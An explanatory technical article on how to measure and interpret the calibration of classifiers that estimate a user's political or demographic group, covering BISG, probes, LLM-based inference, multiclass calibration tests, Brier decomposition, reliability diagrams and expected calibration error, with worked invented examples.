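# Measuring the calibration of classifiers that infer a user's group

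## Classifiers that guess which group a user belongs to

Some AI systems estimate which political, cultural or demographic group a user belongs to, and some adjust their answers based on the estimate. For example, a hypothetical user, Dana, asks a chatbot about property taxes, a hunting licence and a quarrel with her school board, without ever mentioning politics. From her messages, the system estimates a 70% probability that she is conservative. What would have to be true for that 70% to be right?

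Dana's case alone can't show whether the 70% is accurate, because she either is conservative or isn't. Checking it requires many users. The evaluator gathers everyone to whom the system gave 70% and counts how many are conservative. If 70 in every 100 are, the number is accurate. If only 50 are, it is too high, even if the guess seemed sensible for Dana. Calibration is the agreement between these stated probabilities and the observed frequencies.

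A preference group is a set of people, defined by politics, culture or demography, who are assumed to share some preferences. A group classifier is any system that uses what is known about a user to assign a probability to each group. Each probability is the user's score for that group, so Dana's score for "conservative" is 0.7. The group with the highest score is the top guess, and that score is the classifier's confidence. The base rate is the share of a population that belongs to a group. If 40% of this chatbot's users are conservative (again an invented figure), 0.4 is the reasonable score for someone who has not typed anything yet, and Dana's messages have raised hers from 0.4 to 0.7.

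The word "conservative" needs a definition too. Dana might call herself conservative, be registered as an independent and have voted for a Democrat in the last election. A score of 0.7 can be well calibrated for one of those facts and badly calibrated for the other two, so nobody can test it without knowing which fact it refers to.

### Why a system would guess at all

Developers commonly train language models on people's judgments of which answer is better, and pool those judgments into a single reward signal. Pooling hides disagreements that come from differences in values. Pluralistic alignment research tries to preserve them. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) sort the field by a distinction from *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024). An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. A steerable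 model answers faithfully from a given perspective, and a distributional model gives each answer as often as some real population does.

Only the steerable kind has an obvious use for a user's group, and even there somebody can supply the group. *Demographic Pluralism* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for predicting how a country's population would split over a survey question without guessing any individual's group. Given the question and the country, a language model picks the attributes that seem relevant. These always include age and gender, and can include education, religion or ethnicity, depending on the topic. The method combines the attributes into groups, such as young religious women with a degree, using public statistics for each attribute's share. It drops implausible combinations and generates several different viewpoints within each remaining group. It then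 gets a distribution over the answers from each viewpoint and averages the distributions.

On 28,763 country-question pairs from 131 countries, this brought the predicted splits closer to the real ones than Modular Pluralism did, an earlier method that uses separately trained community models. The distance between predicted and real distributions fell by 8% to 26%, depending on the language model and the question set. Oddly, counting every group equally worked slightly better than weighting groups by their size. But the method is given the country and builds the groups itself, so it doesn't infer which group an individual user belongs to and produces no score to calibrate.

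Much of the work on steerable models also supplies the group or preferences instead of guessing them. *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy* (2026) conveys the group through a descriptor in the prompt or through training on the group's survey answers, and *Position* (2026) discusses steering by a preference profile that the user provides. Other methods guess when the user has not provided this information. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) places each user among a handful of learned "prototypes" based on the user's choices between pairs of answers. *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026) starts each new user with a mixture of preference patterns fitted to earlier users and revises the mixture after every choice.

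A chatbot can also guess a user's group without anyone having built a classifier. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave each of several ChatGPT accounts four political opinions, on guns, abortion, diversity programmes and vaccination, but no party. They then asked eight questions on other subjects. The answers mentioned "economy" and "local" more for accounts with Republican-leaning opinions, and "democracy" and "global" more for those with Democratic-leaning opinions. The user saw no probability for any guess about party. The study was small and qualitative, used an older model, GPT-4o, and can't establish whether the model inferred a party or reacted directly to the four opinions.

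*When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (2026) treats inference about users as both central to personalization and a privacy risk. Papers also disagree on whether personalization is a form of steerable pluralism. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) classifies it as one because the model is steered to one user's values. Wu and Bodhwani separate the two because a model that represents a population well may still give individual members unsuitable answers. For group classifiers, separating them seems safer. Conservatives disagree with each other about many things, so even a perfectly calibrated 0.7 probability that Dana is conservative is not a 0.7 probability that Dana holds any given opinion common among conservatives.

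### Four kinds of group classifier

The oldest kind is little more than a pair of statistical tables. US auto lenders and other non-mortgage lenders generally may not collect a customer's race, yet the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, needs it to check them for discrimination. CFPB's *Using publicly available information to proxy for unidentified race and ethnicity* sets out the substitute. The standard technique is Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding, or BISG. It takes in a surname and a place of residence and returns a probability for each racial category. Dasanaike and Imai (2026), in *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction*, give the formula, which in plain notation is

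score for race r = P(r | place) × P(r | surname) / P(r), rescaled so that the scores sum to 1.

Suppose there are only two groups, and group A makes up 20% of the country, 50% of the people in a certain neighbourhood and 60% of the people with a certain surname. The product is 0.5 × 0.6 / 0.2 = 1.5 for A and 0.5 × 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.25 for B. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives A a score of 1.5 / 1.75, or about 0.86. Dividing by the national share keeps the base rate from counting twice, once through the neighbourhood and once through the surname.

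The calculation's main assumption is that surname and place are unrelated among people of the same race, and its estimates are less reliable where this is false. Dasanaike and Imai point out that the assumption can fail when one census category combines groups such as Chinese, Korean, Japanese and Vietnamese Americans, who have different surnames and often live in different places. The 2020 Census list covers 156,620 surnames, each with at least 100 bearers, and leaves out about 10% of the population. For those people the usual version of BISG uses place alone, so our invented person would score 0.5 if their surname were unlisted. The same arithmetic works for other kinds of groups and other countries, and *ℓBISG* (2026) applies a variant built from lists of names to religious sect in Lebanon.

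Trained text and behaviour classifiers learn from examples instead of tables. A developer collects posts from users whose group is on record and fits a model that maps the posts to a probability for each group. The input does not have to be text. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) lists earlier work that inferred personal traits from Facebook Likes, browsing histories and music listening. ChatGPT's age prediction also belongs to this family. These classifiers usually produce probabilities, but the probabilities reflect the base rate of the training examples. A classifier trained on equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats in effect starts from 50%, whatever the split among the users it is later applied to.

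A general-purpose language model needs no such training set, because one can paste in the posts and ask for the group. To get a measure of the model's confidence, one can read the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the group's name as the next piece of text. One can also ask the model to state how sure it is, which researchers call verbalized confidence. Lee and colleagues used verbalized confidence, asking GPT-4o and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B for a party label and a confidence from 1 to 5. On single texts, GPT-4o reached an F1 score (an accuracy measure on which random guessing gets 0.5 here) of 0.647 for posts from Debate.org, a debating site, and 0.624 for Reddit. Their best conventional classifiers got 0.612 and 0.579, respectively.

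GPT-4o's lowest-confidence guesses were hardly better than chance, and its highest-confidence guesses exceeded 0.8, so the 1-to-5 scale ranks guesses usefully. A rating of 4 can be read as a probability only after someone has counted how often guesses rated 4 are right. Guesses that a model makes about the person it is talking to raise further problems, including refusal.

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict an attribute from a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers the model computes while processing text, rather than from the model's answer. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a prototype called TalkTuner around probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They appended the words "I think the [attribute] of this user is" to a conversation, took the 5,120 activations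 at the last word, and passed a weighted sum of them through a logistic function, which converts any number to one between 0 and 1.

Each category had its own probe, so the raw outputs need not add up to 1. For example, the "male" and "female" probes can both give high scores or both give low ones. Treating the outputs as the scores of a single classifier requires rescaling them first, which can change the calibration.

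The TalkTuner probes classified 94% to 98% of held-out conversations correctly, but language models playing assigned characters had written those conversations. Real users seem harder to classify. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) trained probes on chats by people who had reported their own demographics. The probes mostly beat the trivial baselines in some layers, but the best F1 scores were only around 0.4 with all categories and around 0.7 with two balanced categories. The two studies used different models and categories, so the gap between their results doesn't isolate the effect of synthetic data, though dialogue from a model playing a teenager is surely easier to classify than a real teenager's homework question.

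Researchers also disagree about what a good probe result means. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) compared the results of four well-known probing studies, one on user demographics, with what simple features of the input text already predict, and found that the text largely explained some of the claims. This matters a great deal for claims that a model represents its user, but less for calibration. A probe's probabilities can be well or badly calibrated whether it only picks up on vocabulary or reads an internal model of the user.

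### Finding out who was right

This testing requires a record of each user's true group, which in practice is nearly always self-reported. Dasanaike and Imai use voter files from North Carolina and Florida, where voters report their own race. The 3,511 Debate.org users in Lee and colleagues' study identified themselves as Republicans or Democrats.

Reddit has no such field, so Lee and colleagues labelled people by whether their comments won approval in r/Conservative or r/democrats. Five human annotators read samples of the comments, and their majority vote matched these labels 92% of the time. This is decent evidence that the comments look partisan, but weaker evidence of what the commenters would have called themselves. Selecting people whose comments were approved by fellow partisans also leaves out the lukewarm, who are presumably the people a classifier should be unsure about. TalkTuner's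 labels are even further removed from how real people describe themselves, because its users are invented characters whose "true" group is the one specified in the instruction.

For the learned prototypes of *PAL*| there is no record to consult at all.

Each user gets weights that add up to 1 and look like scores, but weights of 0.7 and 0.3 place the user between two prototypes and do not mean a 70% chance of belonging to the first. Other systems do compute a probability for each "type" of user, but they derive the types from the data, and no user has declared membership in one. Wu and Bodhwani warn that a component that predicts choices well need not correspond to any real social group. One can check how accurately such a system predicts choices, but not whether it assigns a user to the correct type, because there is no record of users' true types.

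### What the number is for

Calibration matters mostly when a system uses the scores themselves and not only its top guesses. Discarding the scores can distort estimates of how many users belong to a group. Suppose 100 users each have a calibrated score of 0.7 for "conservative". Counting top guesses gives 100 conservatives, while adding up the scores gives 70, which is about right. Dasanaike and Imai cite work by McCartan and colleagues showing that estimates of racial disparity become severely biased when analysts replace the probabilities with a single assigned race.

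A system can use the classifier's probability for an individual user to decide what to do next. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) describes a system that keeps a probability for each type of user and picks the question whose answer should narrow down the types the most. Chen and colleagues' dashboard starts with every attribute at "unknown", shows a confidence from 0 to 100% as the chat goes on, and lets the user overrule it. A cruder rule would be to adapt to the group when the score is 0.9 or more, ask the user when it is between 0.6 and 0.9, and otherwise answer without adapting.

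Such a rule works well only if the scores are calibrated. If they are, the system adapts to the wrong group for 10 of every 100 users who score 0.9. If only 60 of those 100 belong to the group, the system adapts to the wrong group for 40 without asking any of them.

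## What a calibrated probability promises and what it does not

The 0.9 rule depends on a condition that fits on one line. Let Y be 1 for a user who belongs to the group and 0 for a user who doesn't, let X be everything the classifier has to go on, and let f(X) be its score for that group. The classifier is calibrated for the group if

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = p) = p

for every score p that it gives.

In the definition of calibration, the vertical bar means "among users for whom", and only the score appears to its right. One user may score 0.7 after asking about hunting licences and another after quoting scripture, and both belong to the same group under the definition. Calibration therefore doesn't guarantee that 0.7 is the right probability for either kind of user taken separately. Most mistakes with calibrated scores come from assuming that users with the same score are alike in other ways.

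Calibration lets a developer calculate a decision threshold from the harm each kind of error does. *Classifier Calibration* (Silva Filho, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives the threshold as the harm of a false positive divided by the combined harm of a false positive and a false negative. If treating a non-conservative as a conservative does four times the harm of failing to adapt to an actual conservative, the system should adapt when the probability is at least 4/(4 + 1) = 0.8. With miscalibrated scores the formula gives the wrong threshold, so the developer has to search for a good one using labelled users, and search again whenever the harms change.

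Calibration also helps a developer forecast totals. Höltgen (2026), in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, argues that the reason for having probabilities is to predict how many events will occur without predicting which, but he attaches a proviso about stakes. A forecast of total harm needs calibration among users with equal stakes, and calibration over everyone doesn't guarantee that. If the ten wrong guesses among 100 users who score 0.9 fall mostly on people asking how to vote, and the other 90 want recipes, the harm will exceed what the developer estimated from an average harm per error.

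Calibration also depends on the population. Suppose a classifier is calibrated where half the users are conservative, then moved to a service where 20% are. If conservatives and others each write as they did before, only about 37% of the users it scores at 0.7 will be conservative. Within one population, past results are decent evidence of calibration. Höltgen shows that if scores are off by 0.2 on average across a population, at most about 0.4% of random samples of 500 will show an average error below 0.05. That bound doesn't apply if the test users came from a different population.

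### Three tests for several groups

With more than two groups, "calibrated" has at least three meanings. Suppose a classifier gives a user probabilities of 0.5 for Democrat, 0.3 for Republican and 0.2 for independent.

Suppose a classifier gives a user scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for three parties, with the 0.3 for Republican. Top-label calibration concerns only the highest score. Of all users whose top guess has a confidence of 0.5, half should belong to the party guessed. Class-wise calibration considers each party's score separately, so 30% of users with a Republican score of 0.3 should be Republicans, whatever the top guess was. Full calibration considers all three scores together, so users with exactly this combination of scores should split 50%, 30% and 20% among the respective parties.

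Suppose the classifier gives these same scores to 100 users, who turn out to be 50 Democrats, 10 Republicans and 40 independents (invented figures, like all those below unless a source is named). It passes the top-label test because it guesses "Democrat" with a confidence of 0.5 and is right half the time. It fails the class-wise test badly because the Republican score is three times the actual share of Republicans and the independent score is half the actual share of independents. A chatbot that prepared for the group with the second-highest score would prepare for a Republican, when an independent was four times as likely.

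Papers use the names of these tests differently. Silva Filho and colleagues call the top-label test "confidence calibration". *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) uses "top-label" as here but calls the class-wise test "marginal", and *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists "joint", "canonical" and "strong" as other names for full calibration. In *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions*, Gupta and Ramdas (2021) reserve "top-label" for a stricter test that checks each guessed group separately.

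Gupta and Ramdas have a good reason for wanting to test the guesses of each category separately. In their example, adapted here to political parties, a classifier guesses "Republican" for half its users and "Democrat" for the other half, always with a confidence of 0.6. The Republican guesses are right 20% of the time and the Democrat guesses 100% of the time. Overall, 60% of the guesses are right, so the classifier passes a test that pools them, although 0.6 is wrong for every user. Gupta and Ramdas found a milder version in a real classifier that sorts images into ten categories. Among guesses with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6, average confidence matched accuracy almost exactly, but guesses of one category were right about 20% of the time and guesses of another about 90%. Across four image models, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was often two to three times as large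 when they checked each category separately.

The party version of that example has only two groups. In that case, class-wise and full calibration are equivalent, but the pooled top-label test is not equivalent to them, although Silva Filho and colleagues treat all three as the same. An evaluator with two groups should therefore check one group's score across its whole range, not just the confidence of the top guess.

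One might expect class-wise calibration at least to guarantee the top-label kind. Usually it does, but Silva Filho and colleagues construct an exception with 40 cases. With party names added, it looks like this:

| Users | Democrat score | Republican score | Independent score | Actual Democrats, Republicans, independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 4, 2, 4 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 3, 4, 3 |
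| 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 5, 5, 0 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 2, 7, 1 |

Twenty users have a Democrat score of 0.4, and eight of them (40%) are Democrats, so the score is calibrated. The scores in the other columns are calibrated too. But the top guess has a confidence of 0.4 only in the first two rows, where it is right for 4 + 3 = 7 of 20 users, or 35% rather than 40%. The class-wise test misses this error because it combines the second row, which has too few Democrats, with the third, which has too many. Full calibration also fails, because the users in the third row should split 40 to 60 but split evenly.

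Full calibration would rule out all these cases, but hardly anyone can test it. If the evaluator rounds scores to the nearest tenth, there are 11 possible combinations for two groups, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. At 100 users per combination, testing a five-group classifier would take about 100,000 people who have reported their group. Gupta and Ramdas cite earlier work for the view that full calibration becomes infeasible to achieve or verify with as few as four or five groups. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) gives the amount of data required as the reason researchers turned to weaker versions. Checking each guessed group separately is probably enough for a system that acts only on its top guess. If the system also acts on less likely groups, it needs at least the class-wise test.

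### Calibrated and useless

If 40% of a chatbot's users are conservative, a classifier that ignores every message and gives everyone a score of 0.4 is perfectly calibrated, because 40% of the users with that score are conservative. But it can't help personalize responses, because it doesn't distinguish one user from another.

The flat classifier lacks discrimination, the ability to give members higher scores than non-members. A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen member outscores a randomly chosen non-member, with ties counting half. The flat classifier gives everyone the same score, so it gets 0.5, the same as coin-flipping. Discrimination depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every score would ruin the calibration without changing the discrimination. Accuracy is a separate measure, the share of top guesses that are right. The flat classifier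 guesses "not conservative" for everyone and is right 60% of the time.

The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one figure. It is the squared difference between the classifier's score and the truth (1 for a member, 0 for a non-member), averaged over all users. A member who scores 0.7 contributes 0.09 to the average and a non-member who scores 0.7 contributes 0.49, so lower is better. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) explains that forecasters who state anything other than their best estimate make their expected Brier score worse.

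The same paper credits Murphy with splitting the Brier score into three parts in 1973, and *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the derivation. Put all users with the same score p in one bin, and let q be the share of them who are members. The average squared error in the bin is q(p − 1)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The (p − q)² is the penalty for a wrong score. The q(1 − q) is the error that would remain if the score were right, because the bin still mixes members with non-members. Now let w be each bin's share of all users and let b be the base rate. Averaging q(1 − q) over the bins gives b(1 − b) minus the average of (q − b)², and so

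Brier score = Σ w(p − q)² − Σ w(q − b)² + b(1 − b).

The three terms are called reliability, resolution and uncertainty. Reliability measures miscalibration, so despite its name, a lower value is better. Resolution measures how far the observed rates in the bins differ from the base rate, and a higher value is better. Uncertainty depends only on the population.

Here are four classifiers for the same 100 users, 40 of them conservative. Each divides the users into two halves of 50.

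| Classifier | Scores for the two halves | Conservatives in each half | Accuracy | Reliability | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 0.4 and 0.4 | 20 and 20 | 60% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Calibrated | 0.6 and 0.2 | 30 and 10 | 70% | 0 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Stretched | 0.7 and 0.1 | 30 and 10 | 70% | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| All-or-nothing | 1 and 0 | 35 and 5 | 80% | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |

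Uncertainty is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in every row. The stretched classifier sorts users exactly as the calibrated one does, but its exaggerated probabilities add 0.01 to its Brier score. The all-or-nothing classifier is the most accurate of the four and by far the worst calibrated, yet it has the same Brier score as the calibrated one, 0.20, so the score alone doesn't reveal the difference between them.

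The difference matters because the all-or-nothing classifier's fault is easier to fix. Replacing its scores of 1 and 0 with the observed frequencies, 0.7 and 0.1, lowers its Brier score to 0.15. Changing the flat classifier's scores in this way would not help, because it puts everyone in one bin and would need new information about its users to improve. The all-or-nothing classifier is therefore the better choice when there are enough labelled users to correct the scores.

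The uncertainty term also makes Brier scores from different populations hard to compare. For a group with a base rate of 5%, the flat forecast scores 0.0475, which is better than any score in the table. A classifier should therefore be compared with the flat forecast for the same users, which it beats only if its resolution exceeds its reliability term. Bröcker (2008) extended this kind of split to more than two outcomes in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, and Silva Filho and colleagues work through a three-class example with ten cases. They use Brier's original version of the score, which adds up the squared errors for all classes and runs from 0 to 2. Their classifier scores 0.71, of which 0.19 is miscalibration and 0.52 is the remaining error. The classes make up 40%, 40% and 20% of the cases, so forecasting those base rates for every case would have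 scored 0.64, which is better than the classifier's score.

### Labels and totals

Adding up calibrated scores gives roughly the right total for each group, but counting each user's most likely group may not, and can miss a group entirely. Suppose 1,000 users all get calibrated scores of 0.5 for Democrat, 0.3 for Republican and 0.2 for independent. About 300 of them are Republicans, but the top guess for every user is "Democrat", so counting the top guesses gives 1,000 Democrats and no Republicans.

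Moving the threshold doesn't help. At a threshold of 0.3, the system labels all 1,000 users Republican, and at any higher threshold it labels none. Drawing each user's label at random, using the scores as probabilities, gives about 300 Republicans, but most of them are the wrong people. Labels drawn this way are right for 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 38% of users, compared with 50% for the top guess. The scores are enough to produce both a good total and the best individual guesses, but a system that stores only "Democrat" can't recover the scores later.

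Labels also hide differences in how certain the guesses were. Suppose that users labelled "conservative" all scored 0.9 in one city and 0.6 in another. The scores are calibrated in both cities, but the label is right for 90% of people in the first and 60% in the second. Benger and Ligett (2026) point out in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* that this generally happens when a developer applies one threshold to different populations, even if the scores are calibrated in each population or equal the true probabilities. Developers therefore have to check the labels as well as the scores.

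Labelling is still reasonable when a chatbot has to write one answer for one user, because comparing the score with a threshold is the best it can do for that decision. But the labels can mislead when someone reuses them to describe the user base.

### Membership and preference

Developers want a user's group because of what it suggests about the user's preferences, and the step from one to the other loses more than one might think. Dana's score for "conservative" is 0.7. Say that 80% of conservatives approve of a cap on property taxes and 30% of everyone else does. The tempting shortcut is to call Dana a conservative and put her approval at 0.8. But she has a 0.3 probability of being in the other group, so the expected figure is

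0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.65.

If a chatbot assumes that every user like Dana approves, it will be wrong for about 35 in every 100 of them, though its developer may have expected 20.

The shortcut of going through the label can also predict the less likely opinion. For a user who scores 0.45, the top guess is "not conservative", and most people in that group oppose the cap, so the shortcut predicts that the user opposes it. But the probability that the user approves is 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.55 × 0.3 = 0.525.

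Even the 0.65 figure assumes that, once we know Dana's group, her messages carry no further information about her view of the tax cap. That is unlikely, since she has just asked about her property taxes. The correct calculation uses approval rates among conservatives who write what Dana wrote and among non-conservatives who write it. If those rates are 0.95 and 0.6, expected approval is 0.845. The correct figure can also be lower than 0.65. Conservatives who score only 0.7 may well be less typical than those who score 0.99, and if approval is 0.6 among them and 0.4 among non-conservatives with the same score, expected approval is 0.54. The membership score is equally well calibrated in all these cases, so testing its calibration can't show which one holds.

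*On Individual Risk* (2014) illustrates the general point with a student called Karl. If an observer knows nothing that distinguishes one student from another, the overall failure rate is a reasonable probability that Karl will fail. Once the observer learns that Karl is particularly bright, the overall rate is still correct for the students as a whole but no longer applies to him. Likewise, an observer who has read Dana's messages can no longer apply the average conservative's opinion of property taxes to Dana. A developer who needs to know whether users like Dana approve of the cap should predict approval directly, with the group as one possible input, and check those predictions against users' answers.

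### Whose 70% is it?

The most natural reading is that Dana has a 70% chance of being conservative. Philosophers have a long-standing objection to such claims, called the reference-class problem. Dana belongs to many classes, the frequency of conservatives differs between them, and nothing in the data shows which class is the right one for her.

Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, applies the objection to calibration. She disputes the common claim that scores calibrated within racial groups "mean the same thing" for people of different races. She imagines a risk tool that gives a score of 8 to eight equally large sets of people, one for each combination of two races, two ages and two sexes. Among these people, the predicted outcome occurs for 80% of those who are white, 80% of the 20-year-olds, 67.5% of the women, and 70% of the white 20-year-old women. Emily, a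 white 20-year-old woman with an 8, belongs to all four groups, so her chance could be given as 80%, 67.5% or 70%.

Choosing the narrowest class, which gives 70%, doesn't settle the question, because Emily also has a job, a home town and a medical history, and fewer people match her with each added detail. *On Individual Risk* points out that this narrowing ends with a class containing only the individual. The frequencies may also never stabilize along the way. Only a perfect classifier could be calibrated in every class at once because, as Hu notes, one can always define a class that contains only the people about whom the classifier is wrong. Checking calibration within more subgroups reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Adopting another philosophy of probability doesn't remove it either. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of it affect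 the classical, logical, propensity and subjectivist accounts as well as the one based on frequencies.

Höltgen replies that this isn't really a problem. He treats a probability as the output of a method that selects some facts about a case and turns them into a number. Different methods give different numbers, and the sensible choice is a method one can expect to be calibrated on the sets of cases one cares about. He discusses the 87% risk of breast cancer that Angelina Jolie's doctors estimated for her, presumably from statistics on women with the same genetic mutation. He thinks she was entitled to call it her own risk, as long as everyone understands that the number depended on the doctors' method and was not a fact they had discovered about her.

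*Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein, 2022) shows that data can expose errors in individual forecasts, even though they can't reveal individual probabilities. A world in which every day has a 50% chance of rain produces the same records as one in which somebody fixed the rainy days in advance by tossing a coin. But when two forecasters disagree about many people, the outcomes for those people will show that at least one forecaster is wrong. Suppose classifier A gives 2,000 of 20,000 users a 0.7 probability of being conservative, and classifier B gives the same 2,000 users 0.4. If 1,100 of them (55%) are conservative, both classifiers are wrong about this set, and A can be corrected by lowering its scores there by 0.15.

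That correction reduces A's average squared error by 0.1 × 0.15², or 0.00225, because it applies to a tenth of the users. One then finds another large set of users on which the two classifiers disagree and repeats the procedure. Each correction lowers one classifier's error by at least some minimum amount, and the error can't fall below zero, so the process must end, which happens only when the classifiers agree about nearly everyone. Their shared estimates may still be far from the truth, and two equally good classifiers will still differ about a few people. Roth and colleagues suggest spending more human effort on those cases, or giving the person the more favourable of the two numbers.

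How far Hu's objection holds depends on what the 0.7 is meant to justify. Hu asks for a number that justifies a belief about one particular person, and neither reply provides one. Höltgen wants to justify policies, which apply to many people. When a chatbot might adjust its examples for thousands of users, the policy seems the right thing to judge, and calibration is the right kind of evidence. The case for relying on calibration is much weaker when there are only a few grave decisions. Höltgen concedes that one can't count on calibration over so few decisions, and recommends more caution there.

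Unlike the weather in a forecast, Dana's group is already settled, so the 70% describes the system's uncertainty about her rather than a tendency in her. If the developer also knows that Dana is a teacher and that only half of the teachers who score 0.7 are conservative, then 0.5 is the better estimate for her, provided there are enough of these teachers for that fraction to be reliable.

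## Reliability diagrams and expected calibration error

Most classifiers give almost every test user a different score. If only one user scored 0.7312, the observed frequency at that score is either 0% or 100%. Evaluators therefore put users with similar scores into a bin and compare the bin's average score with its observed frequency.

In an invented example, an evaluator tests a classifier on 200 users who have said whether they are conservative. With only two groups, the classifier's confidence in its top guess is always between 0.5 and 1, and the evaluator divides that range into five bins of equal width. For each bin, the evaluator calculates the difference between the average confidence and the share of top guesses that were right.

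| Confidence | Users | Mean confidence | Right guesses | Share correct | Gap | Gap × share of users |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 20 | 0.55 | 10 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 40 | 0.65 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.0100 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 40 | 0.75 | 26 | 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.0200 |
| 0.8–0.9 | 50 | 0.85 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.0125 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 50 | 0.95 | 42 | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.0275 |

The last column multiplies each gap by the bin's share of the 200 users, so the top row is 0.05 × 20/200 = 0.005. The column adds up to 0.075, which is the expected calibration error, or ECE. As a formula,

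ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |a_b − c_b|,

where n_b is the number of users in bin b, n is the number of users in the whole test, a_b is the share of correct guesses in the bin and c_b is its mean confidence. To test one group's score instead of the top guess, the evaluator bins users by that score over the whole range from 0 to 1. Then a_b is the share of users in the bin who belong to the group, and c_b is their mean score.

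### Reading the diagram

A reliability diagram plots the share of correct predictions against the mean confidence, with one point for each bin and a diagonal line where the two are equal. *Smooth ECE* (Błasiok and Nakkiran, 2024) traces the diagram to tables that meteorologists drew up around 1920. In the invented test, all five points lie below the diagonal.

Some diagrams place each point at the middle of its bin. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* recommends the mean confidence instead, because confidences may not be spread evenly across a bin. Suppose the classifier's mean confidence in the 0.9–1.0 bin is 0.98 and 95% of its guesses there are right. A point at the middle of the bin, 0.95, would sit on the diagonal and hide the overconfidence of 0.03.

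The points alone don't show how many users are in each bin. In the test, the 0.5–0.6 bin and the 0.8–0.9 bin have the same gap, but the second has more than twice as many users, so it adds more than twice as much to the ECE. A diagram therefore needs a histogram of the scores beneath it. The histogram also reveals the flat classifier, whose diagram looks perfect because its single point is on the diagonal. *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) similarly found that two ways of correcting scores were much harder to compare on diagrams that showed calibration but not how informative the scores were.

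For the top guess, a point below the diagonal means overconfidence and a point above it means underconfidence. For one group's score, a point below the diagonal means the score is too high and a point above it means the score is too low. A classifier can be overconfident even when a group's score is too low. Suppose 35% of the users who score 0.2 for "conservative" are conservative. Their point lies above the diagonal, but the classifier's top guess for them is "not conservative" with a confidence of 0.8, and that guess is right only 65% of the time, so the classifier is overconfident.

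If a two-group classifier is overconfident about both groups, its group-score curve is flatter than the diagonal, above it on the left and below it on the right. If the whole curve lies below the diagonal, the classifier overestimates how many users belong to the group. This can happen when a developer moves the classifier to a service where the group is rarer. The other group's curve then lies above the diagonal.

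A point can also miss the diagonal by chance. *Regression Diagnostics meets Forecast Evaluation* (2021) cites an argument by Bröcker and Smith for adding consistency bars, which show how far each point would typically stray if the scores were calibrated. For a bin of n users with mean confidence c, about 95% of results from a calibrated classifier fall within 2 × √(c(1 − c)/n) of c. The observed 0.50 in the 0.5–0.6 bin is well inside its range of 0.33 to 0.77. The 0.65 in the 0.7–0.8 bin is also inside its range, which starts at 0.61. Only the 0.84 in the 0.9–1.0 bin falls outside its range, which starts at about 0.89. The test is good evidence of overconfidence above 0.9, but each of the other bins, taken alone, is consistent with calibration.

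### What the single number leaves out

ECE doesn't reflect the direction of each gap. A classifier that was underconfident by 0.075 throughout would have the same ECE as the one in the test, although its developer would need to raise the confidences instead of lowering them.

Unlike the ECE, the signed error shows whether a classifier is overconfident or underconfident on average. It is the mean confidence minus the share of correct guesses over all users, here 0.785 − 0.71 = 0.075. It equals the ECE in this case only because every bin is overconfident. Errors in opposite directions cancel in the signed error, so an evaluator needs both figures. For example, if half the users have a confidence of 0.9 with 80% of guesses right, and the other half have 0.6 with 70% right, the signed error is 0 and the ECE is 0.1.

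Another option is the maximum calibration error, the widest gap in any bin, which was 0.11 in the test. It suits a system in which one bad range of scores could do serious harm. But it is very sensitive to noise in small bins. Even if the classifier were perfectly calibrated, a bin of 20 users with a confidence of 0.55 would fall about 0.09 from the diagonal on average.

*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that errors can also cancel inside a bin. The 0.8–0.9 bin has a gap of only 0.05. Suppose 25 of its users had a confidence of 0.81, with 23 guesses right, and the other 25 had a confidence of 0.89, with 17 right. The classifier would be underconfident by 0.11 on the first 25 and overconfident by 0.21 on the second 25, an average gap of 0.16. The bin would still have a mean confidence of 0.85 and 40 right guesses out of 50, so its gap would still be 0.05.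 Splitting it in two would raise the ECE from 0.075 to about 0.10.

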